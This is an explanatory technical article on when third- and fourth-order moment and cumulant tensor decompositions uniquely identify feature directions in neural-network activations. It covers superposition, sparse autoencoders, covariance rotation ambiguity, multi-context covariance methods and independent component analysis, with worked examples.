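# When higher-order decompositions of neural activations recover unique interpretable features

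## What does it mean to split activations into features, and what would make the answer unique?

In a language model, each layer of the neural network produces a vector of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. This vector is the layer's *activation* at that token, and its length d is several thousand in large models. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work inside, often describe an activation as a sum of *feature directions*, vectors that each represent one property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. Many different sets of directions usually fit the same activations. Higher-order decompositions are methods that narrow the choice using averages of products of three or more activation coordinates. Under certain mathematical conditions, only one set of directions fits those averages.

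### Features, directions and superposition

The obvious unit for describing an activation is the neuron, which is one of its coordinates. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but this seems to be rare in large language models, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues observed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Many respond to several unrelated things. A direction is a more general unit, since it can combine many neurons with different weights. Word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, are familiar evidence that directions can have meaning. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as though one direction represented gender and another royalty.

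It is harder to say what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input, or any property that people can understand. They leaned towards a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this was slightly circular. Their objection to the broadest definition bears directly on uniqueness: cat and car seem to be features, while cat + car and cat − car seem to be mixtures. The activations need not bear out that intuition. Write c and k for the two directions, and s₁ and s₂ for how strongly each is present. Then

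s₁c + s₂k = ½(s₁ + s₂)(c + k) + ½(s₁ − s₂)(c − k).

Both sides are the same vector, so someone who sees only that vector cannot tell whether the network represents cats and cars or the two mixtures.

The general model behind such sums is

x = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₙaₙ + noise, or in short x = As + noise.

Here x is the activation. The feature directions a₁, …, aₙ are the columns of the matrix A and form the *dictionary*. The entries of s are the *sources*, the strengths of the features on a given input. The sources change from token to token, while the dictionary stays fixed. A feature may be a complicated function of the text; only the step from sources to activation is linear. The noise term is whatever the sum misses. Theorists often drop it, but it may be large in a real network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points to concepts that span several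 dimensions and to quantities that vary along curves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the linear picture as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

Nothing in the model limits the number of features n to the number of dimensions d. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, and a dictionary with n > d is *overcomplete*. At most d directions can be mutually perpendicular, so some directions in an overcomplete dictionary must overlap, and a measurement along one of these also picks up a little of the others. In high dimensions the overlaps can be small. The largest absolute cosine between any two of the n directions is at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))). For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, this lower bound is about 0.016.

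Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial features and found that superposition appeared once the features were sparse (rarely active). For instance, five features in two dimensions formed a pentagon. In large language models, superposition is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress. One reason is that neurons can respond to several things even in a network with room for every feature.

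An example from Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, is small enough to check by hand. It places three colours in two dimensions:

red = (1, 0), green = (−½, √3/2), blue = (−½, −√3/2).

A dark red (one third of full red, with no green or blue) and a medium salmon (full red, with two thirds each of green and blue) both have the activation (⅓, 0). This is because the three colour directions sum to zero, so adding equal amounts of all three doesn't change the activation. If a sparsity rule allows at most two colours at once, every point in the plane corresponds to exactly one combination of colour amounts. But the rule also excludes salmon and white, which need all three.

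Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small networks trained on the activations of a larger one, with the same preference for sparsity. An encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds an offset and sets negative results to zero, which gives one non-negative number per feature as an estimate of s. A decoder multiplies these numbers by a second matrix, whose columns are the estimated directions, and adds another offset to rebuild x. Training reduces the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the estimated sources, each weighted by the length of its decoder column. Without that weight, an SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking the sources and lengthening the columns, without becoming any sparser. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, fitted SAEs with up to 34 million features to the middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer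 than 300 features were active on an average token, and the rebuilt activations explained at least 65% of the variance. The objective favors accurate and sparse reconstruction, but this does not by itself establish that only one dictionary is optimal or that two training runs would find the same one.

### Moments, tensors and rank

Higher-order methods start from statistics of x instead of a reconstruction error. A *moment* is the average, over many inputs, of a product of coordinates. The first moments are the averages of xᵢ and form a vector, while the second moments are the averages of xᵢxⱼ and form a d × d matrix. The third moments, the averages of xᵢxⱼxₖ, form an array with three indices, called a *tensor* of order three. The array of all moments of a given order is a *moment tensor*. Many of its entries repeat because the order of multiplication does not matter. Janzamin, Ge and colleagues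 (2019), in *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors*, count d(d + 1)(d + 2)/6 distinct entries at order three. At d = 4,096, that is about 11 billion entries, compared with 8 million at order two.

The *outer product* a⊗b⊗c of three vectors is the array whose entry at position (i, j, k) is aᵢbⱼcₖ. A tensor of this form has *rank one*. A *canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition* writes a tensor as a sum of rank-one terms, and the *tensor rank* is the smallest number of terms needed. *Coupled tensor models for probability mass function estimation* (2025) lists other kinds of tensor rank, including multilinear and block-term rank.

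Feature directions enter the moment tensor most plainly when only one feature is active at a time. A product of two different sources is then always zero, so only the cubes survive the averaging:

average of x⊗x⊗x = m₁ a₁⊗a₁⊗a₁ + … + mₙ aₙ⊗aₙ⊗aₙ,

where mⱼ is the average of sⱼ³. Each feature contributes one rank-one term, and that term contains its direction. Janzamin and colleagues introduce the method with a model of documents that has the same shape. Each document has a single topic, each topic has its own word probabilities, and the chances of seeing three given words together form a sum with one term per topic. When several features are active at once, cross terms spoil the formula. For independent sources, *cumulant tensors*, which are moment tensors with the part due to lower orders removed, restore it.

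Let two features in two dimensions have the vectors a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (1, 2). Suppose each feature is active on one input in ten, always at strength 1, and the two are never active together. Ten times the third moment is then the 2 × 2 × 2 tensor T = a₁⊗a₁⊗a₁ + a₂⊗a₂⊗a₂. The table gives its eight entries as two slices, one for each value of the third index k.

| Slice and row | a₁⊗a₁⊗a₁ | a₂⊗a₂⊗a₂ | T |
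|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, i = 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 2 |
| k = 1, i = 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 |
| k = 2, i = 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 |
| k = 2, i = 2 | 0, 0 | 4, 8 | 4, 8 |

In a rank-one tensor, the rows of every slice are multiples of one another. The first slice of T has rows (2, 2) and (2, 4), which are not multiples of each other, so T does not have rank one. T is the sum of two rank-one tensors, so it has rank two.

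### The same answer in a different order and scale

We can recover a₁ and a₂ from the eight entries of T alone, because T has only one decomposition into two terms. A matrix of rank two or more splits into rank-one terms in infinitely many ways, whereas low-rank tensors of order three or higher have an essentially unique CP decomposition under mild conditions, as Sidiropoulos, De Lathauwer and colleagues explain in *Tensor Decomposition for Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2016). But the Tucker decomposition, which also allows terms that combine different components, has the same ambiguity as matrix decomposition, according to Janzamin and colleagues.

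"Essentially" allows for two changes that no method can rule out. We can reorder the terms of a sum, and we can scale up one vector in a term if we scale down another to match. In the model x = As, this means we can renumber the features, or double a direction and halve its source. Dictionaries that differ only in these ways count as the same, and A is *identifiable* when the distribution of the data determines it up to such changes.

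Neither freedom is a problem. A feature's index has no meaning, and a person has to name the feature anyway. The scale works like a unit of measurement. Janzamin and colleagues illustrate this with students' test scores that depend on verbal and quantitative ability. The same student has the most quantitative ability whatever unit it is measured in. Likewise, once a convention fixes the sign, rescaling a feature changes neither which tokens activate it nor which of two tokens activates it more. Rescaling does affect comparisons between different features, so saying that one is twice as strong as another requires a convention, such as unit length for every direction. Replacing cat and car with cat + car and cat − car is different because it changes which properties count as features.

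### Recovering directions and recovering source values

When features outnumber dimensions, the directions may be determined even though the source values are not. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, draw this distinction for independent component analysis (ICA), which recovers A from x = As by assuming that the sources are statistically independent. If n is at most d and the columns of A are linearly independent, multiplying x by a left inverse of A returns s. If n exceeds d, some combination of the columns, with coefficients that are not all zero, adds up to zero. Adding those coefficients to s leaves x unchanged, so a single activation does not determine its source values.

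The feature directions, by contrast, affect the whole distribution of activations. In the three-colour example, if the amount of each colour varies independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the activations fill a regular hexagon whose sides are parallel to the three feature directions. Plotting enough activations therefore reveals the directions. But at the activation (⅓, 0), the amount of red can be anything from ⅓ to 1, and more data will not narrow that range.

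Limiting how many features are active can narrow the possible feature values. Shi and colleagues cite a classical result that if at most k of n sources are nonzero and the dictionary A is known and has suitable properties, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k) is enough to recover every source exactly. Finding the values in an overcomplete model therefore requires knowing A and making an assumption about each input, such as a limit on how many sources are active.

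The directions are not always determined either. If no source is Gaussian and no two directions lie on one line, independence is enough to fix them. A single Gaussian source can undo this, as Wang and Seigal show with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Let e₁ and e₂ be exponential random variables and g₁ and g₂ standard Gaussian ones, all independent. The sources e₁, e₂ − g₁ + g₂ and g₁ + g₂ are then independent too, and they give the activation

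x = (e₁ + g₁ + g₂, e₂ + 2g₂).

The directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2), with the independent sources e₁ + g₁, e₂ and g₂, give exactly the same activation x, so even a perfect record of x cannot show whether the third direction is (1, 1) or (1, 2).

### Four questions about a set of features

The claim that a method has found a network's features can mean several things, and four questions keep them apart.

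The question of *identifiability* is whether perfect knowledge of the activations' distribution would determine a unique dictionary. We can answer it with theorems that make assumptions about the sources and the directions.

*Estimation* concerns what a researcher can do with finite data and computing power. Sample averages only approximate the true moments, and a dictionary that exists in principle may take too much data or time to find.

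*Interpretation* concerns whether people can say what a feature stands for. Templeton and colleagues tested this by checking whether the relevant concept is reliably present when the feature is active. They had another language model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well the text matched the feature's description, from 0 to 3.

A feature is *used* if the network's later computation depends on it. To test this, an experimenter raises or lowers the feature's activity and checks whether the output changes accordingly.

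The answers to these questions can differ. Shi and colleagues point out that a decoder may read source values accurately while the dictionary behind them stays unidentified, and that a feature with a good description in words may play no part in what the network does. Evidence that the network uses a feature does not establish that the feature is unique either. Researchers have found a direction that pushes a language model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that other structures in the same model may also represent refusal and affect its behaviour.

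## Why can the covariance of the activations not settle which features are there?

Covariances are the simplest statistics that relate activation coordinates to one another. Once we subtract the mean activation from every x, the covariance of coordinates i and j is the average of xᵢxⱼ, and these averages form a d × d matrix C. Estimating C takes far less data than estimating third or fourth moments. However, a single covariance matrix never determines the dictionary on its own, although several from different kinds of text sometimes can.

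### The rotation problem

Assume that x = As without noise, and that the sources have mean zero, variance one and no correlation with one another. Setting the variance to one only fixes the scale. The average of ssᵀ is then the identity matrix I, and

C = average of xxᵀ = A (average of ssᵀ) Aᵀ = AAᵀ.

An orthogonal matrix Q is one with QQᵀ = I. It rotates or reflects vectors and leaves their lengths and angles alone. Replacing A by AQ gives

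(AQ)(AQ)ᵀ = A QQᵀ Aᵀ = AAᵀ,

which is the same covariance. The sources that go with AQ are Qᵀs. They too are uncorrelated and have variance one, so the new dictionary meets every assumption that the old one met. Cat + car and cat − car are an instance: if the cat and car sources are uncorrelated and equally variable, so are their sum and difference. Vijayaraghavan (2020), in *Efficient Tensor Decomposition*, calls this the rotation problem.

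If there are as many features as dimensions, A has d² unknown entries, but C has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, each giving one equation. At d = 4,096, that is 16.8 million unknowns and 8.4 million equations. The difference, d(d − 1)/2, is the number of angles needed to specify a rotation in d dimensions.

The covariance does not even determine how many features there are. Suppose the three colour directions from the previous section, which lie in a plane at 120° to one another, have uncorrelated sources of variance one. The activations then have covariance 1.5 I in that plane. Two perpendicular features of variance 1.5 give the same covariance, whichever way they point in the plane, so we cannot tell from C whether the features are in superposition.

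More data would only improve the estimate of C. If the activations are Gaussian, the mean and covariance fix their whole distribution, so no other statistic can help. A method that uses only pairwise moments in effect makes a Gaussian approximation to the data, as Janzamin and colleagues put it, even when the data contain more information than those moments capture.

The ambiguity also affects comparisons between networks. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) studied standard linear measures of how alike two networks' activations are. Suppose both networks represent the same n features, with uncorrelated sources of equal variance, but each compresses them into d dimensions with its own random matrix. When n is much larger than d, two of the measures give a similarity of about d/n. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, that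 is about 0.004, even though the features are identical. In simulations, pairs of networks that shared only some of their features could score higher than more compressed pairs that shared all of them.

### What principal component analysis adds

Principal component analysis (PCA) picks one member of this family of dictionaries. It takes the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of C (vectors that C lengthens or shortens without turning), and the eigenvalues are the variances along them. If no two eigenvalues are equal, the directions are unique apart from their signs.

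The principal components are unique because they are required to be perpendicular, but nothing in x = As implies that the features are. Suppose the features are a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (1, 1), with uncorrelated sources of variance one. The covariance is then [[2, 1], [1, 1]]. The features lie at 0° and 45°, whereas the principal components lie at about 32° and 122°. The first component lies between the two features, and the second is far from both. An overcomplete dictionary has more features than dimensions, so its features cannot all be perpendicular.

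Ordering components by variance is a convention too. Doubling one activation coordinate changes the components and may change their order, although the network's features stay the same. PCA gives the k-dimensional linear summary of the activations with the smallest squared error, and when there are fewer features than dimensions, it finds the subspace they span. But it does not determine which directions within that subspace are the features.

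Whitening multiplies every activation by C^(−1/2), which turns the covariance into the identity. Every direction then has variance one, so PCA can no longer rank directions by variance. If n = d, the whitened dictionary is an orthogonal matrix, so finding the features reduces to finding one rotation, which the covariance does not determine.

### Cattell, Harshman and the search for real factors

Psychologists faced the rotation problem decades before anyone analysed neural networks. Factor analysis explains people's scores on many tests by a few underlying abilities, such as the verbal and quantitative ability of the earlier example, and any rotation of these abilities explains the correlations between tests equally well. Louis Thurstone, a leading factor analyst, called the search for one true set "an illusory hunt for absolutes". Harshman (1970), in *Foundations of the PARAFAC procedure*,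 replied that Thurstone's view holds only for factors used as convenient descriptions. One general intelligence and a set of correlated abilities may fit the same test scores, but they lead to different predictions about the effects of drugs or brain damage.

The usual remedy was to rotate towards "simple structure", in which few factors influence each test. This resembles an SAE's preference for sparsity, except that it favours zeros in A instead of in the sources. Defenders of simple structure pointed out that the same factors kept appearing in different studies. Harshman objected that if the real factors do not have simple structure, the rotation will distort them, and may well distort them in the same way every time. Agreement between studies would then be evidence that the factors have a stable relation to something real, but not that they are the real factors.

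The psychologist Cattell (1944) proposed an alternative in *"Parallel Proportional Profiles" and other Principles for Determining the Choice of Factors*. It requires each factor's weights to stay in proportion from one group of people to the next. Suppose two groups take the same tests, and verbal ability varies twice as much in the second group while quantitative ability varies equally in both. The weight of verbal ability then doubles on every test, and the quantitative weights stay the same. The weights of a mixed factor, verbal plus quantitative, grow on vocabulary tests but hardly change on arithmetic tests, so the requirement rules it out. Cattell considered this requirement the most fundamental of seven principles for choosing a rotation, and tried to prove that it gives a unique answer.

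Cattell's version allowed only perpendicular factors and two data sets. Harshman extended it to oblique factors and any number of data sets, which made it a CP decomposition of a three-way array. Harshman also published a uniqueness proof by Robert Jennrich. In one test, Harshman used recordings of 11 people saying 8 vowels, with four frequencies measured for each vowel. From these 352 numbers, Harshman recovered a unique set of three factors and judged that they agreed well with what phoneticians knew about vowel quality.

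### Two contexts, one dictionary

The same idea works for covariances. Let a *context* be any group of inputs, and suppose that the dictionary is the same in every context while the variances of the sources change. If the sources are uncorrelated within each context, the covariance in context t is

Cₜ = A Dₜ Aᵀ,

where Dₜ is a diagonal matrix of source variances. Stacking these matrices gives a third-order tensor, which is the sum of the terms aⱼ⊗aⱼ⊗vⱼ. Here vⱼ lists the variances of source j in all the contexts, its *variance profile*. Each entry of the tensor is still an average of only two coordinates multiplied together; the third index comes from the contexts.

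Return to a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (1, 1). Let the source variances be (1, 1) in the first context and (4, 1) in the second. Then

C₁ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and C₂ = [[5, 1], [1, 1]].

The first principal component moves from about 32° to 13° between the contexts, although the features have not moved. To find the features, multiply C₂ by the inverse of C₁:

C₂C₁⁻¹ = [[5, 1], [1, 1]] [[1, −1], [−1, 2]] = [[4, −3], [0, 1]].

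This matrix has the eigenvector (1, 0) with eigenvalue 4, and the eigenvector (1, 1) with eigenvalue 1. These are the two feature directions, and the eigenvalues are the factors by which the source variances changed. The calculation works because the two copies of Aᵀ cancel:

C₂C₁⁻¹ = A D₂ Aᵀ (Aᵀ)⁻¹ D₁⁻¹ A⁻¹ = A (D₂D₁⁻¹) A⁻¹.

Multiplying in the other order gives C₁⁻¹C₂ = [[4, 0], [−3, 1]], with eigenvectors (1, −1) and (0, 1). These eigenvectors are the weights that recover the sources from an activation. For example, since x = (s₁ + s₂, s₂), the first coordinate minus the second is s₁. When features are not perpendicular, the direction used to measure a feature differs from the feature's own direction.

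### Simultaneous diagonalisation

With more contexts, the procedure is called simultaneous diagonalisation or Jennrich's algorithm. Vijayaraghavan describes it for general third-order tensors. For covariances, it has four steps.

1. Estimate the covariances C₁, …, C_T.
2. Draw two sets of random weights, and use them to form two weighted sums of the covariances, M and M′.
3. Compute M times the pseudoinverse of M′ (the ordinary inverse if n = d). The eigenvectors with the n largest eigenvalues, ignoring sign, are the feature directions.
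4. Solve the linear equations Cₜ = A Dₜ Aᵀ for the variances.

The proof that the algorithm works also proves that the answer is unique. It assumes that the feature directions are linearly independent, so n can be at most d, and that no two features have proportional variance profiles. Random weights help because two features with the same variance ratio between contexts 1 and 2 may still differ in context 3.

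The method fails if the ratios are equal everywhere. Suppose both variances in the example rise from 1 to 4. Then C₂ = 4C₁ and C₂C₁⁻¹ = 4I, so every vector is an eigenvector and the rotation is again undetermined. In a larger dictionary, if a group of features has proportional profiles, the method can identify only the subspace they span. Nearly equal ratios are also a problem, because small errors in the covariances then rotate the eigenvectors by large angles.

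Bi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Is a Riesz Energy*, calculated how many samples this requires for Gaussian sources with n = d. The number must grow at least as fast as d² with two contexts, d log d with three, and d with four or more. At d = 4,096, these are about 17 million, 34,000 and 4,096, ignoring constant factors that the theory doesn't specify. The sample sizes they proved sufficient grow faster, as d³ for two contexts and d² for three. Two contexts require so many samples because they reduce each feature to a single ratio, and thousands of ratios lie close together on a line. More contexts help only if they spread the profiles in new directions. Eight contexts whose profiles all lie on a line are no better than two in this respect. Taking eigenvectors of just one weighted sum, after whitening, loses the benefit of extra contexts in the same way. Jennrich's algorithm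 also reduces each profile to one ratio, so with noisy data it is better to fit all the covariances together.

A good fit to two covariances is no evidence for the model, because any two invertible covariance matrices can be written as A D₁ Aᵀ and A D₂ Aᵀ with a square A and diagonal D₁ and D₂, whatever produced the data. In the three-colour example, raising the variance of red from 1 to 4 changes the covariance from 1.5 I to [[4.5, 0], [0, 1.5]]. The method fits both covariances perfectly, but it returns (1, 0), which is red, and (0, 1), which is neither green nor blue. A third context adds d(d − 1)/2 conditions that a false model can violate.

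The method recovered red because only red changed. Features with constant variance and noise with constant covariance cancel out of the difference C₂ − C₁. If only one feature's variance changes, the difference is a multiple of aaᵀ, where a is that feature's direction, so the direction can be recovered however many other features there are. If several features change, applying the algorithm to differences between three or more contexts can identify them if their directions are linearly independent and their changes in variance are not proportional to each other. Superposition is therefore less of an obstacle when contexts differ in few features. Kruskal's theorem covers some overcomplete dictionaries without this restriction.

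The assumption of uncorrelated sources can also be relaxed. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (Xu, Parkkonen and colleagues, 2026) allows any correlations between the sources, provided that contexts differ only in how much they scale each source. Covariances still identify A, but in the worst case the guarantee needs about 4.4 million contexts for 100 features. Far fewer were often enough in tests on simulated data and brain scans. This theorem, too, assumes linearly independent directions.

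### Contexts in a language model

Text offers many possible contexts, such as different languages, subjects or positions in a document, and there is good evidence that these affect activations. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, averaged activations over each text and found that the averages cluster by topic. Averages at each position trace a smooth curve, often a spiral. These results concern means, which are subtracted when a covariance is computed. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to what the method needs, finding that correlations between activations at different tokens depend on the position in the text. It remains to be shown that one fixed dictionary with changing variances can account for such differences.

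The same study found that the preceding 500 tokens can explain up to 80% of an activation's variance, which suggests using time lags as contexts. The lagged covariance is the average of xₜxₜ₋ₖᵀ, where t is now the token's position and k the lag. If each source is correlated only with its own past, this matrix also has the form A D Aᵀ, and the entries of D depend on how long each feature persists. *Identifiability in Blind Source Separation through Stabilizer Shrinkage* (2026) simulates three Gaussian sources whose correlations from one step to the next are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. One lag constrained the rotation only weakly, and adding lags generally tightened the constraint. Language may not fit the assumption, however, because one feature's past can predict another's present, as when an opening quotation mark makes a later closing one likely. A clearly asymmetric lagged covariance would suggest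 this, since A D Aᵀ is always symmetric.

Features in language models seem to persist for different lengths of time, but the evidence comes partly from methods designed to find such differences. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports high-level features that vary smoothly along a text and carry more of its meaning than the faster-changing ones. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which learns a timescale for each feature, points out that the earlier method's training objective encourages this smoothness. Its own slow features are smooth partly because the method averages their activity over time. Before that averaging, their activity is less smooth than that of ordinary SAE features.

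Several researchers have used pairs of second-order matrices from language models for narrower purposes than finding a dictionary. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) looked for a direction representing truth in Llama-2-7b. They took pairs of statements that differ mainly in whether they are true, and compared the variance of the pairs' sums with that of their differences. Truth should largely cancel in the sums, and everything else in the differences. On five datasets where an earlier method, contrast-consistent search, worked well, their probes came within two percentage points of its median accuracy and did not share its dependence on random starting values. Their setup is close to the favourable case in which few features change between contexts, and they had chosen the feature in advance.

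*Skin-Deep* (2026) uses a model before and after alignment training as its two contexts. It compares the covariances on the same prompts and looks for directions whose variance is larger in the aligned model. Its method, contrastive PCA, takes eigenvectors of a difference between covariances. These eigenvectors are perpendicular, as in ordinary PCA, so treating several of them as features would adopt PCA's convention that features are perpendicular.

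*DMDIntel* (Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov, 2026) is the nearest attempt with time lags. It fits a matrix B that predicts each token's activation from the previous one, hₜ₊₁ ≈ Bhₜ, and takes the eigenvectors of B. Apart from centring, the least-squares solution for B is the lag-one covariance times the inverse (or pseudoinverse) of the ordinary covariance. This is the two-context calculation again, so under the source model the eigenvectors would be feature directions. But *DMDIntel* fits B separately to each text, and the texts have at most about 100 tokens, far fewer than the activations have dimensions. It uses the five leading eigenvectors to rank tokens by their importance to a classification. These rankings agreed with those of GPT-4.1 better than rankings from PCA did, which is evidence that the method is useful for that task but does not bear on uniqueness. *Decoding Transformer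 Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) applies the same technique from layer to layer, with one matrix for each topic.

Nobody seems to have published the full experiment, which would fit one dictionary to a language model's covariances from many contexts and test it on held-out contexts. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) ranks interpretability among the least developed uses of tensors in the field. The interpretability studies it describes decompose a model's weights or its overall computation instead of covariances from different contexts.

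## What do third and fourth moments add?

The covariance of the activations determines the dictionary only up to a rotation. Third and fourth moments can determine the rotation if the sources are statistically independent, meaning that the strength of one feature carries no information about the strengths of the others. This is a stronger assumption than zero correlation, and features in language may well violate it. If the sources are independent, at most one of them is Gaussian, and there are no more features than dimensions, then the activations determine the whole dictionary, and simple algorithms can find it.

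### Cumulants and the sum formula

Even independent sources leave unwanted terms in the fourth moments. Suppose s₁ and s₂ are independent, with mean zero and variance one. The average of s₁²s₂² is then 1 × 1 = 1, although the two features have nothing to do with each other. Cumulants subtract such terms. For activations with mean zero and covariance C, the entries of the fourth cumulant tensor are

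κᵢⱼₖₗ = (average of xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ) − CᵢⱼCₖₗ − CᵢₖCⱼₗ − CᵢₗCⱼₖ.

The second cumulant is the covariance, and the third is the third moment of the centred data. For a single source s with mean zero, the fourth cumulant is κ₄(s) = (average of s⁴) − 3(average of s²)².

The general definition starts from the function M(t), the average of exp(t·x), where t is a vector of the same length as x. Its partial derivatives at t = 0 are the moments of x. The cumulants are the partial derivatives of K(t) = log M(t) at the same point. The logarithm matters because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Since x = As gives t·x = s₁(a₁·t) + … + sₙ(aₙ·t), independence implies

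K(t) = K₁(a₁·t) + … + Kₙ(aₙ·t),

where Kⱼ is the corresponding function for source j. Now differentiate m times. By the chain rule, each derivative brings out one coordinate of aⱼ, so at t = 0

κₘ(x) = κₘ(s₁) a₁⊗…⊗a₁ + … + κₘ(sₙ) aₙ⊗…⊗aₙ,

with m copies of the direction in every outer product. The cumulant tensor is therefore a sum of rank-one terms, one for each feature. The similar formula for raw moments required that only one feature be active at a time, whereas here any number may be active at once. The formula also holds when n exceeds d.

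The cumulant tensor of independent sources is diagonal, so every entry that involves two different sources is zero. Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025) also give the converse in *Beyond independent component analysis*. If these mixed entries vanish at every order, and the cumulant generating function K is finite near t = 0, the sources are independent. A diagonal fourth cumulant alone is weaker evidence of independence, because dependence can show up at another order.

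### Two dictionaries with the same covariance

Take two independent sources with variance one and fourth cumulant κ. One possible dictionary consists of the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1). Another consists of the same axes turned by 45°, which are (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. Both give the identity matrix as covariance, but their fourth cumulants differ:

| Entry of the fourth cumulant | Axes | Axes turned by 45° |
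|---|---|---|
| 1111 | κ | κ/2 |
| 1122 | 0 | κ/2 |

In the turned dictionary, each feature contributes κ(1/√2)⁴ = κ/4 to both entries. If each source is a random sign, +1 or −1, then κ = 1 − 3 = −2, and the activations are the four corners of a square. Its sides are parallel to the axes for the unturned dictionary and at 45° to them for the turned one.

For axes turned by any angle θ, the sum formula gives

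κ₁₁₁₁ = κ(3 + cos 4θ)/4 and κ₁₁₁₂ = κ(sin 4θ)/4,

while κ₁₁₁₁ + κ₁₁₂₂ equals κ at every angle. We can therefore work out κ first, and then 4θ up to a full turn, which fixes θ up to a quarter turn. A quarter turn only swaps the two features and reverses the sign of one, so it leaves the dictionary essentially the same. The calculation fails if κ = 0, because every entry is then zero.

### Comon's theorem and the Gaussian exception

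Pierre Comon proved the general result in 1994. As Wang and Seigal state it, a square, invertible dictionary with independent, non-constant sources is identifiable if and only if at most one source is Gaussian.

The proof uses the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. If two linear combinations of the same independent variables are independent of each other, the theorem implies that every variable appearing in both is Gaussian. Suppose a second invertible dictionary B, with independent sources r, gives the same activations, so that As = Br. Then r = B⁻¹As, so each new source is a linear combination of the old ones. By the theorem, a non-Gaussian old source can appear in only one new source. If exactly one old source is Gaussian, it too can appear in only one, because two new sources that shared only that source would be correlated. Since B⁻¹A is invertible, each old source appears in exactly one new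 source, and each new source is a rescaled copy of one old source. B is therefore A with its columns reordered and rescaled.

This argument can fail for two Gaussian sources because their correlations can cancel. If g₁ and g₂ are independent standard Gaussians, g₁ + g₂ and g₁ − g₂ share both variables, but g₁ contributes 1 to their covariance and g₂ contributes −1. The two combinations are therefore uncorrelated, and because they are jointly Gaussian, they are also independent. The joint density of g₁ and g₂ depends only on the distance from the origin, so a scatter plot of the two looks the same after any rotation.

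Cumulants also show why Gaussian sources are the exception. For a standard Gaussian, K(t) = t²/2, whose derivatives above order two are zero, so a Gaussian source contributes nothing to the sum formula at those orders. Ribot and colleagues cite a classical result that no other distribution has cumulants that are all zero from some order onwards. A non-Gaussian source whose moments exist must therefore have a nonzero cumulant at some order above two, though not necessarily the third or fourth. After whitening, the cumulant of a given order determines a square dictionary exactly when at most one source has a zero cumulant at that order.

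Even when several sources are Gaussian, the directions of the non-Gaussian sources remain unique, provided no two directions in the dictionary lie on the same line. This is another classical result, which Wang and Seigal use in their proof. If a layer contained some sparse features and many Gaussian ones, the sparse features would still have unique directions, and only the Gaussian part would be ambiguous.

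### How far from Gaussian is a feature?

The simplest model of a sparse feature is a source that equals 1 on a fraction p of inputs and 0 on the rest. Its variance is p(1 − p). Each further cumulant is p(1 − p) times the derivative of the previous one with respect to p, which gives

κ₃ = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) and κ₄ = p(1 − p)(1 − 6p(1 − p)).

Dividing κ₃ by the variance to the power 3/2 gives the skewness, and dividing κ₄ by the squared variance gives the excess kurtosis. Rescaling the feature changes neither, except that a negative factor reverses the sign of the skewness.

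| Frequency p | κ₃ | κ₄ | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 31.6 | 995 |
| 0.01 | 0.0097 | 0.0093 | 9.8 | 95 |
| 0.1 | 0.072 | 0.041 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| 0.211 | 0.096 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.125 | 0 | −2 |

Rare features are extremely non-Gaussian by these measures. The third cumulant is zero only at p = 0.5, and the fourth only near p = 0.21 and p = 0.79, so every on/off feature has at least one nonzero cumulant of these two orders. However, a rare feature's cumulants are small before we normalize by its variance, so it adds only a small term to the cumulant tensor of the raw activations unless its direction vector is long.

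Real features also vary in strength when active. The 2026 book *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* uses a source that is zero most of the time and Gaussian otherwise, scaled to variance one. If p is the probability that the source is active, its excess kurtosis is 3(1 − p)/p, which is 297 at p = 0.01. The distribution is symmetric, so its third cumulant is zero for every p, and a third-order method would miss all such features.

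Mixing features lowers these large values. If a direction combines k independent features equally, each with variance one and excess kurtosis κ, its excess kurtosis is κ/k. For 4,096 whitened features with p = 0.01, a random direction has an expected excess kurtosis of about 0.07, compared with 95 for each feature direction. This contrast makes the features stand out, but nearly all directions in the space look almost Gaussian.

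### Gaussian noise

Suppose the activation is As + g, where g is Gaussian noise with mean zero and covariance N, independent of the sources. The noise adds ½tᵀNt to K(t). This term is quadratic in t, so its third and higher derivatives are zero, and the cumulants above order two do not change. Janzamin and colleagues state the fourth-order formula for ICA with such noise. The noise can be stronger in some directions than in others, and we do not need to know N.

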